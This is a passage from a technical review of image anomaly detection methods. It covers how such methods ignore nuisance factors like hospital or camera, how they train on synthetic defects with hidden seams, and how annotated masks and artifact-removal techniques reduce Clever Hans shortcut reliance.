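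None of these figures directly measures how much nuisance information remains in the features. The usual test is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the camera from the features. If it does no better than chance, it has found no usable information about the camera. The 2022 preprint includes no probe, although its abstract describes the features as free of nuisance information. In the abstract of the 2023 published version, Cohen and colleagues wrote only that the method "aims to learn" such features, which fits the evidence better.

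### A causal diagram of the problem

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, worked out what statistical property such features should have. They call each source of images, such as one hospital, an environment. In their causal diagram, an arrow means that one thing influences another:

E → Xₑ ← W → Xₐ

E is the environment and W is whether the object is anomalous. Xₑ is the style of the image, such as its staining, and Xₐ is the content that makes an object normal or anomalous. The encoder computes the features Z from both Xₑ and Xₐ.

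Good features should depend on the image only through Xₐ. In this diagram, Xₐ is independent of the environment E, because the only path between them outside Z passes through Xₑ, where two arrows meet, and sharing an effect does not make two causes dependent. Good features must therefore also be independent of E.

Something else, U, may influence both W and E. For instance, the sickest patients might go to one hospital. Content and environment are then related through W, because that hospital's slides contain more tumours. Carvalho and colleagues show that in this case the features should be independent of the environment only among images with the same anomaly status. The features of healthy tissue should be distributed the same way at every hospital, and so should those of diseased tissue.

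An anomaly detector trains on normal images, so it can impose only half of this condition. Carvalho and colleagues call their training term partial conditional invariant regularization (PCIR). It adds up the differences between the feature distributions of normal images for every pair of environments:

PCIR = Σ MMD(normal features from e, normal features from e′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of examples. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose each image has a single feature value, and the similarity of two values is exp(−d²), where d is their difference. If hospital A's images have the values 0 and 1 and hospital B's have the same values, the squared distance is 0. If hospital B's values are 2 and 3 instead, it is about 1.17. Training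 lowers this distance along with the detector's usual loss.

A weight controls how much PCIR counts, and too high a weight can ruin the detector. Carvalho and colleagues give an example in which three numbers describe each object. An object is normal if the first two numbers are equal, and the third number is the environment. Features that keep only the first number ignore the environment, but they can't distinguish the normal object (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). In the extreme case, the network maps every image to the same point. In their experiments, performance rose with the weight and then fell, and the best weight ranged from 0.1 to 100 depending on the detector and dataset. Choosing the weight by AUROC requires some labelled anomalies, which many factories don't have.

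### New hospitals, backgrounds and colours

The most realistic test used Camelyon17, a set of lymph node images from five hospitals. The detectors were trained on tumour-free tissue from two hospitals and tested on finding tumours at all five. The table shows AUROC for four of the six detectors, averaged separately over the two training hospitals and the three new ones. The student–teacher detector trains one network to imitate the features of a pretrained one and uses the difference between their features as the anomaly score.

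| Detector | Training hospitals | New hospitals | Training hospitals, with PCIR | New hospitals, with PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| MeanShifted | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Red PANDA | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

PCIR reduced the drop in AUROC at new hospitals for all four detectors. The remaining gap is small for MeanShifted and Red PANDA but still 0.07 or more for the two detectors with the highest AUROC. The benefit also depends on the training set. When the training images came from three hospitals, PCIR raised reverse distillation's AUROC by less than 0.01 at the other two.

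Without PCIR, Red PANDA lost more performance at new hospitals than MeanShifted, even though Red PANDA uses nuisance labels and MeanShifted does not. In Red PANDA's original tests, every camera angle appeared somewhere in the training data and only certain combinations were missing, whereas a new hospital has no training examples. Learning to ignore the difference between hospitals A and B doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore what is peculiar to hospital C.

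In a second test, water birds were the normal class and land birds were the anomalies. Of the normal images, 3,498 had land backgrounds and 184 had water backgrounds. Without PCIR, reverse distillation had an AUROC of 0.673 on land backgrounds and 0.617 on water backgrounds. PCIR raised these to 0.734 and 0.723. The background matters much less with PCIR, but the detector still misranks more than a quarter of normal-anomaly pairs for other reasons.

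Carvalho and colleagues also changed the hue, texture, lightness and position of small images of clothing, one after another. After all four changes, MeanShifted's AUROC was 0.643 without PCIR and 0.703 with it, compared with 0.751 and 0.764 on unchanged images. The student–teacher detector stayed near chance with or without PCIR. They ran the same test on handwritten digits, but their table of digit results repeats the Camelyon17 figures exactly. The table also includes a detector that they say they could not get to work on the digits, so the numbers almost certainly come from Camelyon17.

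### Dropping the features that change most

Another approach takes less computation because it leaves the network unchanged and discards some of its features. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, Stylist. It uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each feature's distribution moves between training environments. For two equally large sets of numbers, this is the average gap between corresponding values after sorting both sets. If a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in one environment, the distance is 3 when its values in another are 4, 5 and 6, and a third when they are 1, 2 and 4. Stylist averages the distances over all pairs of environments and drops the features with the highest averages.

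The gains are modest. With a nearest-neighbour detector, AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.851 on objects pasted onto landscapes, from 0.590 to 0.603 on satellite images from a new continent, and from 0.506 to 0.508 on objects drawn in new styles. The largest gain was 0.08, which raised one detector from below chance to 0.499. On the pasted objects, rescaling every feature vector to the same length without dropping any features gave 0.862, better than dropping features without rescaling.

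Smeu and colleagues report the best result across different numbers of dropped features, so the gain can't be negative. Choosing that number using data from the training environments changed the results by less than 0.015, but several gains are smaller than that.

In an earlier paper, *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness* (2023), a classifier could guess which of nine landscapes an image showed almost as well from the top-ranked 15% of features, the ones that are dropped, as from all of them. The ranking therefore finds features that reveal the environment. But a random half of the features did equally well, so this information is spread widely. Dropping the top 15% would probably leave plenty of it behind, and neither paper reports a probe of the remaining features.

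Stylist also assumes that style changes more between environments than content does. If one production line makes mostly steel parts and another mostly brass ones, the features that describe the metal will shift most, and Stylist will drop them.

### When the nuisance is evidence

All these methods assume that the nuisance is unrelated to the anomaly, which can easily be false in a factory. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that, in their setting, the nuisance never affects whether an image counts as anomalous.

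Suppose machines A and B each make 1,000 parts a day. Machine B runs too hot, which darkens its photographs and causes defects. Machine A makes 10 defective parts a day and machine B makes 100.

An engineer labels the machine as a nuisance and trains features that are fully independent of it across good and defective parts together. The features of machine A's parts then have the same distribution as those of machine B's, so a detector with one threshold must flag the same number of parts from each. A perfect detector would flag 10 parts a day from machine A and 100 from machine B. If this one flags 10 from each, it misses at least 90 of machine B's defects. If it flags 100 from each, at least 90 of the parts it flags from machine A are good. Any number in between also leads to at least 90 errors a day.

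The conditional version avoids this problem. It requires only that good parts look alike across machines and that defective parts do too, and a perfect detector satisfies both. PCIR, which compares only good parts, doesn't force the 90 errors either.

PCIR can still discard evidence of a defect. Suppose good parts from machine A have a brightness of about 100 and good parts from machine B about 80. Machine B then overheats and scorches some parts, which lowers their brightness to 60. A detector that compares brightness with the nearest normal value would measure a gap of 20. But PCIR encourages the network to ignore brightness because it differs between the two machines' good parts. The scorched parts then look normal unless scorching also changes something else, such as the texture. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that invariance among normal images is enough when the anomaly doesn't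 influence the style, but scorching does influence it by darkening the image.

This loss follows from the aim of the method. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026), which concerns prediction in general, describes causal approaches as keeping features with a stable link to the target and discarding those whose predictive value is specific to one environment. Brightness is the second kind of feature in this factory, because a value of 80 is normal for machine B but would be alarming for machine A.

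The simplest alternative is to subtract each machine's average brightness. Good parts from both machines are then near 0 and the scorched part is at −20, so the machines match and the defect stays visible. The detector has to know which machine made each new part, and a new machine needs its own average. Subtracting the average also hides any fault that darkens all of a machine's parts equally.

The hospital data could have the same problem. Carvalho and colleagues point out that patients' ages and other illnesses also differ between hospitals. If older patients have more tumours and their healthy tissue also looks different, a detector that ignores every difference between hospitals may ignore some of what a pathologist would use. They report only averages over all tumours, which can't show whether this happened.

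### Factors without labels

For a factor with good labels, the evidence supports a real reduction in reliance, and near-removal when every value of the factor appears in training. The evidence doesn't extend to unlabeled factors. Red PANDA's reconstruction term even works against ignoring them, because G has to rebuild the whole image from the features and a single label. For example, if the label identifies only the camera, the features have to encode the lighting.

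Labelling more factors helps only up to a point, because PCIR has to match every pair of environments. Five cameras and four lamps make 20 environments, or 190 pairs. Carvalho and colleagues call the extension to many factors a non-trivial challenge. They also cite methods that estimate the environments without labels, but these need enough auxiliary information about the images.

Later methods need less labelling. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) lets the user describe in words which properties matter, then transforms the features of a vision-language model to fit. A phrase replaces thousands of labels, but the user still has to think of the property. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) addresses how to separate domain shift from defects in the features of large pretrained models.

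Carvalho and colleagues' clothing test doesn't show whether reliance moves to an unlabelled factor, because all the altered properties differed between the two training environments, so the labels covered them all. In the Whac-A-Mole study, classifiers trained with labels for only one shortcut became more dependent on the other. SmallNORB would be a good dataset for testing whether anomaly detectors do the same, since each image also has a known lighting condition and camera height. Someone could train Red PANDA with labels for the horizontal camera angle alone, then change the lighting and compare the rise in false alarms with DN2's. Cohen and colleagues' preprint doesn't include this comparison.

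## Hiding the seams of synthetic defects

A detector can learn from camera and hospital records which differences to ignore, but not what a defect looks like. To teach it that, some engineers use software to add defects to pictures of good parts. An artificial defect made from a normal input is called a synthetic anomaly. A network can train on thousands of them with exact labels because the software records which pixels it changed.

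Training on synthetic defects can introduce another artifact. The easiest way to make a defect is to cut a rectangle from one place and paste it somewhere else, which leaves an abrupt border, or seam, around the patch. If every training defect has a seam and no good image does, a network can get every label right by finding seams, without learning how the surface should look. A real dent has no such border, so the detector may miss it.

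Seams appear only in the training images, whereas backgrounds and lighting also appear in the test images. Ordinary results on MVTec AD, which has real defects, therefore give some evidence of how much a detector relies on seams. Results on other synthetic defects give much less, because most of those defects also have seams.

### CutPaste

Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, cut a small rectangle from a good image, sometimes rotated it or changed its colours, and pasted it back at a random place. They then trained a network g to separate the good images x from the altered ones CP(x) by minimising the average of

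CE(g(x), 0) + CE(g(CP(x)), 1)

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives more probability to the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the network's features for good images and used each new image's distance from the centre of that curve as the anomaly score, instead of the network's own output. A real defect therefore doesn't have to resemble a pasted patch, as long as its features are far from those of good images. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the pasted examples and the real defects hardly overlapped, but both lay apart from the good images.

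Li and colleagues were already worried about easy shortcuts and tried several ways of filling the rectangle. AUROC on the real defects of MVTec AD was 71.3 with plain grey, 76.1 with a random colour and 90.9 with a patch from the same image. Adding long, thin patches as a third class raised it to 95.2. The detector did better as the filling came closer to the real surface, which fits the idea that the network learns very little from a conspicuous patch.

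They also tested the finished detector on squares, ellipses, hearts and digits placed on good images, and it scored 98.3. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the shapes, though new to the network, all had hard edges. A detector that responded only to seams would probably do well too.

### Mixing in a patch from another image

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, worked with medical scans, where many abnormalities have no sharp edge. Their method, FPI, takes the same region from two people's scans, A and B, and mixes them. Inside the patch, each pixel i becomes

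A′ᵢ = (1 − α)Aᵢ + αBᵢ

The mixing factor α is random, between 0 and 1. The network estimates α at every pixel, and its estimate is the anomaly score. Mixing reduces the seam but does not remove it. With α = 0.25, the step at the border is a quarter as high as with a plain paste.

Tan's team tried two easier versions of the task, and both made the detector worse. In one, they swapped whole patches, so the mixing factor α was always 0 or 1. In the other, they mixed the patches but labelled every mixed patch 1. Neither network could reliably find other kinds of synthetic anomaly.

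Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the network may detect only discontinuities. To test this, they rotated or blurred entire brain scans, which creates no patch border, and the scores rose. They also ran FPI on DeepLesion, a collection of CT scans with real lesions, where its AUROC was 0.648 and four reconstruction-based detectors scored between 0.405 and 0.501. FPI had reached 0.932 on brain scans with synthetic anomalies, so the synthetic test did not predict this poor result. The drop doesn't come only from the switch to real anomalies, because the two tests use different organs and some of DeepLesion's "normal" slices may contain lesions that nobody marked.

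### Poisson blending on a row of pixels

If two images differ in brightness, even a diluted patch has a visible border. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation*, replaced the mixing with Poisson image editing, a technique from 2003 for cloning an object from one photograph into another. It copies the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their values, then works out new values that keep those differences as closely as possible and meet the surrounding image at the edge. For a patch h, the new brightness f minimises

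∬ₕ |∇f − v|², with f equal to the surrounding image on the edge of h

Here ∇f is the gradient, which measures how fast the brightness changes in each direction, and v is the gradient of the source patch. The minimum satisfies Δf = div v, the Poisson equation, which gives the method its name. On a pixel grid this becomes one linear equation for each pixel in the patch. On a single row, where every pixel has two neighbours, the equation is

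2fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ − fᵢ₊₁ = 2sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ₊₁

where s is the source row. Suppose the surface has the values 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, and the patch covers the middle three. The source comes from a brighter image with a small bump: 60, 60, 70, 60, 60.

| Method | Resulting row | Step at left edge | Step at right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Pasting | 20, 60, 70, 60, 24 | 40 | 36 |
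| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 20, 40.5, 46, 41.5, 24 | 20.5 | 17.5 |
| Poisson blending | 20, 21, 32, 23, 24 | 1 | 1 |

The source is 40 too bright at the left end of the row and 36 too bright at the right end. Poisson blending subtracts a straight line from 40 to 36 (40, 39, 38, 37, 36). This removes the seam but keeps the bump of 10.

### Seamed and blended patches on real anomalies

Tan's team compared FPI with PII, its blended version, on chest X-rays with real diseases and on ultrasound images of fetal hearts. They reported average precision, whose chance level is roughly the share of anomalies in the test set, so the chance column below comes from their image counts.

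| Test set | Chance | FPI, mixed patches | PII, blended patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men | 0.56 | 0.533 | 0.690 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.58 | 0.586 | 0.703 |
| Fetal heart, four-chamber view | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.723 |
| Fetal heart, three-vessel view | 0.52 | 0.710 | 0.929 |

On the X-rays, FPI did no better than chance, while blending raised performance clearly above chance. The ultrasound results are harder to interpret because the anomalies include healthy hearts seen from the wrong view, and Tan and colleagues attribute the 0.929 score partly to the small dataset. Their example heatmaps are more informative. FPI responded to sharp edges, which they blame on the patch borders in its training images, while PII responded to specific areas that looked unusual.

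Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021) made the cleanest comparison in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*. They trained the same network on MVTec AD with each kind of synthetic defect, used its output directly as the score, and drew patch sizes the same way each time. The table gives image AUROC on real defects, and NSA is their own method.

| Training defects | Ten objects | Five textures | All 15 |
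|---|---|---|---|
| CutPaste, hard seam | 85.6 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| FPI, softened seam | 81.6 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| PII, blended | 87.7 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| NSA, blended, moved and resized | 96.5 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

FPI and PII differ essentially in how they combine the two patches, so the 7-point gap between them is the best available estimate of how much hiding the seam helps. Switching from FPI to PII raised the score on metal nuts from 88.4 to 98.9 but lowered it on capsules from 87.5 to 84.9 and on hazelnuts from 86.0 to 82.7. Schlüter and colleagues repeated only the NSA runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

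The original CutPaste detector, trained on rectangular patches alone, scored 90.9, about six points more than the version in the table. The two setups differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that the seam degrades a distance in feature space less than it degrades the network's direct output.

*nnOOD* (2022), which compared these training tasks, also found that FPI and CutPaste did not seem to help with medical anomalies and that the blended patches helped more. Training took 27 passes through the data with CutPaste, 89 with NSA, 273 with FPI and 313 with PII. *nnOOD* attributes the differences to how easy the defects are to see. FPI's patches were hard to find, but training on them still didn't seem to help, so a difficult task isn't enough if the seam remains.

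### Changing the patch's size and place

Hiding the seam created a new problem. PII takes its patch from the same position in another image, so if the products are always aligned, the patch nearly matches what it replaces. Schlüter and colleagues warn that such an "anomaly" may just be normal variation, which would teach the network to flag good parts.

NSA takes a rectangle from one good image, resizes it, and blends it into another at a different position. The rectangle's width, as a fraction of the image's width, is 0.06 plus a random amount that averages 0.2, within limits set for each product. Most patches are therefore small or slim, and a few are large. NSA may add up to three or four patches to an image. For products on a plain background, it also checks that each patch contains enough of the object, because otherwise many patches would end up in the background.

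FPI and PII give every pixel in the patch the label α. In the row above, PII would therefore label the pixels with values 21 and 23 anomalous, even though Poisson blending left them unchanged. NSA also changes the labeling, computing each label from how much the pixel changed, so only the pixel that went from 22 to 32 would count as anomalous.

These choices mattered almost as much as the blending. When Schlüter's team kept the blending but chose patches the way CutPaste does, the overall AUROC fell from 97.2 to 91.4, and on screws from 90.2 to 56.3. Using elliptical patches instead of rectangles made practically no difference (97.0), perhaps because a blended rectangle no longer looks rectangular.

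A detector can also cope with a visible seam. DRAEM (2021) fills blob-shaped masks with textures from unrelated photographs and doesn't match their edges to the surface. Its AUROC was 98.0, slightly above NSA's. But it has an extra network that first tries to repair the image, so that a second network can compare the repaired image with the original. Without the repair step, its AUROC was 93.9.

### Smears and vanishing stains

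Poisson blending can produce an artifact of its own when a patch lies across the outline of a product. Suppose the original row is 20, 20, 20, 60, 60, with the table on the left and the product on the right. Blending in a patch of uniform brightness gives 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. The sharp outline is now a smear, and the product's brightness has bled into the table. In colour images, hue bleeds in the same way.

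The usual remedy compares the source gradient with the original gradient at each point and keeps the larger one. In this row it would preserve the outline, but Schlüter and colleagues found that it caused visible artifacts more often where a patch edge lay near a sharp contrast, such as the outline of a product. They used it for textures and X-rays but not for the MVTec AD objects. They didn't measure whether their detector relied on either kind of artifact.

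Blending can also erase a defect. A uniform stain with the value 60 has no internal gradient, so on a surface with the value 20 it becomes 20 everywhere. NSA was trained on blended defects but still found real stains on tiles and carpets, and white writing on hazelnuts. Weak defects seem to be the more general problem. *Confidence-Aware and Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Localisation* (2023) multiplies the source gradients by a scaling factor because PII's patches were not abnormal enough. With a factor of 3, the bump in the first row would grow from 10 to 30, and the edges would still match.

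No blending method helps with artifacts in real images. On one chest X-ray, NSA responded more strongly to tubes on the patient's body than to the abnormality a radiologist had marked. Tubes are rare in the healthy training images, and very ill patients probably have them more often, which could lead to a Clever Hans effect.

### Traces of an image generator

Much recent work creates synthetic defects with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) notes that simple rules for altering images need few resources and are easy to control, but often fail to reproduce the complexity of real defects. Some generators need a few real examples of defects. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a model given 50 real images of three kinds of printing defect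 generated 500 new images of each kind. Others, such as *MIRAGE* (2026), need only normal images and send requests to a commercial-style image generator without access to its internals.

The printing-defect generator draws the complete product together with its defect, so there is no seam. But the defective training images are then entirely generated, while the good ones come from a camera. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025), which studies fake-image detection rather than anomaly detection, describes the subtle traces that generators leave and reports that classifiers relying on them often fail on images from a different generator. An anomaly detector trained this way could learn to rely on such traces, and would then miss real defects, because camera images lack them. This is an inference from the fake-image work, and how often it happens is uncertain. One way to check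 would be to run good images through the generator without adding a defect and see whether their anomaly scores rise.

Synthetic defects can also be mislabeled. *FLASH* (2026) finds the generated defect by looking for differences in the image, but random texture changes and reconstruction artifacts also show up as differences. A detector trained on these as defects would learn to flag them. *FLASH* therefore uses a vision-language model to reject any crop that doesn't look like a plausible defect, and then tests the crop's contrast. It reuses the accepted defects on many normal images, which saves computation but again requires joining a foreign patch to a new surface.

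Not everyone has switched to generators. *SurvAD* (2026) still pastes textures through noise-shaped masks, as DRAEM did.

### Synthetic defects on real containers

*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) tests noise-shaped defects on 3,085 photographs of reusable containers, which show wear and discolouration even when they have no defects. A supervised classifier trained on real good images and synthetic defects, using features from a fixed pretrained network, had an AUROC of 0.70 on real defects, compared with 0.88 when given 10% of the real defects. On the MVTec AD textures, synthetic defects alone had worked as well as real ones (0.995 against 0.994).

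To see why, they measured the average change that synthetic and real defects each cause in the features, and computed the angle between the two changes. The angle would be 0° if the changes had the same direction and 90° if they were unrelated. It was 42° for the MVTec AD textures, 65° for the objects and 73° for the containers. So a good benchmark result with synthetic defects may not carry over to a factory.

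The classifier trained on DRAEM's defects reached only 0.65, whereas three anomaly detectors, including DRAEM, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 with the same kind of noise and no real defects. Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that, for these detectors, a synthetic defect apparently only has to differ from a good part. Nine other kinds of noise gave no reliable improvement, and neither did masks that matched the real defects in size and lay mainly on the container. One of the three detectors, SuperSimpleNet, fell to 0.42 with these masks because they were too small for it. None of the synthetic defects came close to real ones in the features, so it is still unclear whether truly realistic defects would help.

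## Retraining with annotated defect maps

A factory that has run an inspection system for a while usually has a few real defective parts. An inspector can outline the damage on their photographs, which gives engineers a small set of ground-truth masks to train on. In explanation-guided retraining, an engineer looks at the detector's heatmaps and notices, for example, that much of the score on a scratched part came from a shadow beside the scratch. The engineer outlines the scratch and retrains the detector with a penalty on any score outside the outline. A typical loss of this kind is

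L = L₀ + λ Σⱼ (1 − Yⱼ) Rⱼ²

Here L₀ is the original training loss, Rⱼ is the heatmap value at pixel j, and λ weights the penalty. Yⱼ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, so the penalty applies only to heatmap values outside the outline.

Most detectors need a separate calculation, such as relevance propagation, to produce the heatmap. Liznerski's team built a detector that outputs its heatmap directly, which makes the penalty much simpler to apply.

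### A network that outputs its own heatmap

Many image networks end in fully connected layers, which make every output value depend on every position in the image. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) introduces a detector without these layers, Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD). It uses only small sliding filters and pooling steps, so each output value depends on one limited region of the photograph, called its receptive field. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the output is a 28 by 28 grid, and each value depends on a region of 62 by 62 pixels.

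If φ is the network's output at one position, the heatmap value there is

A = √(φ² + 1) − 1

This is 0 when φ is 0 and grows almost in proportion to φ when φ is large. The anomaly score is the sum of all 784 values, so the heatmap is an exact breakdown of the score. To enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, the software replaces each value with a bell-shaped spot centred on its receptive field and adds up the spots.

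FCDD is a one-class detector, but it needs some anomalies to train on. These can be unrelated photographs or synthetic anomalies. For MVTec AD, Liznerski and colleagues added coloured blobs to pictures of good parts, which they call confetti noise. With M as the average of the 784 heatmap values, and y as 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal image, the loss for one image is

L = (1 − y) M − y log(1 − exp(−M))

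Training therefore lowers the average for normal images and raises it for anomalies.

FCDD's restricted network makes it somewhat less accurate. On 30 classes of ImageNet photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for a similar detector with fully connected layers.

### What a mask adds to the loss

The image-level loss depends only on the average score, so it can be the same whether high scores come from the object or from an artifact. Suppose a horse is the anomaly and covers 200 of the 784 grid positions, while a watermark in the corner covers 8. If the network assigns 98 to each watermark position and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1 and the loss is about 0.46. Assigning 3.92 to each horse position and 0 elsewhere gives the same average and loss.

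When masks are available, Liznerski and colleagues apply the loss to individual pixels of the enlarged heatmap:

L = (1/m) Σⱼ (1 − Yⱼ) Aⱼ − log(1 − exp(−(1/m) Σⱼ Yⱼ Aⱼ))

where m is the number of pixels. The first term is the total score outside the mask, divided by m, and the second falls as the score inside the mask rises. With a mask around the horse, and ignoring the enlargement, the network that scores the horse still has a loss of 0.46. The network that scores the watermark has a first term of 1 and an infinite second term, because it gives the horse no score at all. (On a normal image the mask is empty and the second term as printed would always be infinite, so the software presumably skips it there.)

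On a normal image, the first term lowers the score everywhere, as the image-level loss already did, so the masks add information only about the defective images. They can correct the detector's reliance on an artifact that tends to accompany defects, such as an inspector's chalk arrow or a separate table where staff photograph rejected parts. But they add no information about a lamp or a resizing routine that changes after training.

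### Results with about five annotated defects

For each MVTec AD category, Liznerski and colleagues randomly picked one real defective image per defect type and added it to the training set with its mask. This added three to eight images per category, about five on average. The table shows pixel AUROC for the categories where the masks changed it most or least.

| Category | Without masks | With masks |
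|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Screw | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Tile | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Zipper | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Transistor | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Leather | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Fourteen of the 15 categories improved, and the spread between categories halved. Pills gained by far the most. Defect-free pills have coloured specks, so a detector that had learned to flag coloured blobs may have flagged the specks until the masks marked them as normal. This explanation is a guess, because Liznerski and colleagues don't discuss the pills separately.

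The gain is real, but it is weak evidence about artifacts because nobody changed an artifact in this experiment. Pixel AUROC also depends strongly on cosmetic choices. Without masks, widening the bell-shaped spots that enlarge the grid raised pixel AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92, more than the masks added. Liznerski and colleagues didn't report how well the retrained detector separates good images from defective ones on MVTec AD, although that separation determines whether a part leaves the factory.

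Later detectors also locate defects better without training on any real ones. Cascade Patch Retrieval, for example, reached a pixel AUROC of 98.9 out of 100 using only artificial defects. Annotated masks are therefore no longer necessary for locating defects on this benchmark. They would be useful only if they corrected artifact reliance that remains even with better features.

### The watermark on the horse photographs

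The best-known artifact of this kind is in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with labels such as "horse" and "car". *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises statistics of small image patches. Both were supervised classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, and both classified horses very well.

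About a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, a line of text in the lower left corner, and the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps concentrated on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, that classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse".

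Liznerski and colleagues adapted this experiment to FCDD. They trained it with the horse photographs as anomalies and ImageNet photographs as normal images, so a sound detector should highlight the horses. Some heatmaps were high only on the tag. Others were high on bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses are jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also found that the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles as evidence for horses.

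This shows that a one-class loss doesn't prevent a detector from relying on artifacts, but the set-up is closer to training a classifier than to factory inspection. The training set contained many examples of the anomaly, and the tag marked the anomalous class. A detector trained only on normal images can't learn that a tag accompanies horses, and would react to the tag only because it is unfamiliar.

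The evidence is also only visual. Liznerski and colleagues show example heatmaps but don't report how many horse photographs depended on the watermark or how the score changed without it. They suggest cleaning or extending the training data as a remedy. They used the pixel-wise loss only on MVTec AD, so they didn't test whether masks around the horses would have stopped the detector from relying on the watermark.

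The missing experiment is to outline a few horses, retrain the detector, and then cut the tag from horse photographs and paste it onto normal ones, keeping the threshold fixed throughout. Comparing how much these edits change the scores before and after retraining would measure how much the detector still relies on the tag. Fences need the same test, because a detector that stops relying on the tag may rely more on fences. The outlines may not prevent this, since a rail in front of a horse lies inside the horse's outline.

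### Removing a known artifact from a classifier

More evidence exists for supervised classifiers, although none of it comes from anomaly detectors. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, review several losses that penalise heatmap values in the wrong places, including "Right for the Right Reasons". They distrust this approach because other researchers had shown that a model can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, so a network can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the same features.

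Class artifact compensation targets the artifact rather than the heatmap. Software groups the heatmaps of each class by similarity, and a person checks the unusual groups for artifacts. One version then adds the artifact to training images of every class and continues training. A watermark that appears on cartons, trucks and puzzles alike no longer helps the model tell them apart.

Anders and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, after colouring a fifth of the images of one digit. The networks classified about 99% of ordinary test images correctly. When every test image had the colour, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, because they classified nearly every coloured image as that digit. Compensation brought accuracy back close to its original level.

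Results on ImageNet photographs were uneven. Compensation clearly helped with Chinese characters on pictures of cartons. It also helped with a jigsaw pattern on pictures of puzzles, though accuracy on fully altered images, which had collapsed, recovered to only about 50%. It helped slightly with mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, and hardly at all with a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks or a small logo at the edge of carton pictures. In several of these cases the artifact had little effect to begin with, so there was little to correct.

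Adding the artifact inside the network, as a direction in feature space, seemed to work much better. But Anders and colleagues tested the repaired network by adding the same direction, so the test shows only that the network no longer responds to that direction. If the direction represents the artifact poorly, the real artifact can still affect the network's output. The heatmaps suggest that this happened with a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, where the network kept using part of the pattern.

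A second version of the method needs no retraining. It replaces each feature vector's component along the artifact's direction with the average for clean images, much as SPARC does for lighting. This can also erase real evidence along that direction.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) also suppresses the artifact's influence inside the classifier. It trains a small extra network that rewrites the classifier's features as a longer list in which each entry tends to stand for one thing, then sets the entries that correlate most with the artifact to zero.

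They tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones had a coloured patch beside them. On malignant lesions with a patch, the hardest group, a standard network's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9% with 25 labelled images per group. An older network, AlexNet, improved less, from 38.6% to 52.8%. With AlexNet on bird photographs, two existing methods did better than this one at every number of labels tested.

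In one variant, Ahsan and colleagues labelled only benign lesions, with and without patches, and the standard network still reached 74.3% on the hardest group. This could matter for anomaly detection because a factory usually has normal images with and without a known artifact, so it could find the affected features without any images of defects. It is uncertain whether the remaining features would still respond to defects, and Ahsan and colleagues tested only classifiers.

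### Artifacts that nobody suspected

All these repairs need someone to notice the artifact first, and people can miss it when they inspect heatmaps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the deep network's heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes and found nothing wrong. After software grouped the heatmaps, they discovered that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which usually continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

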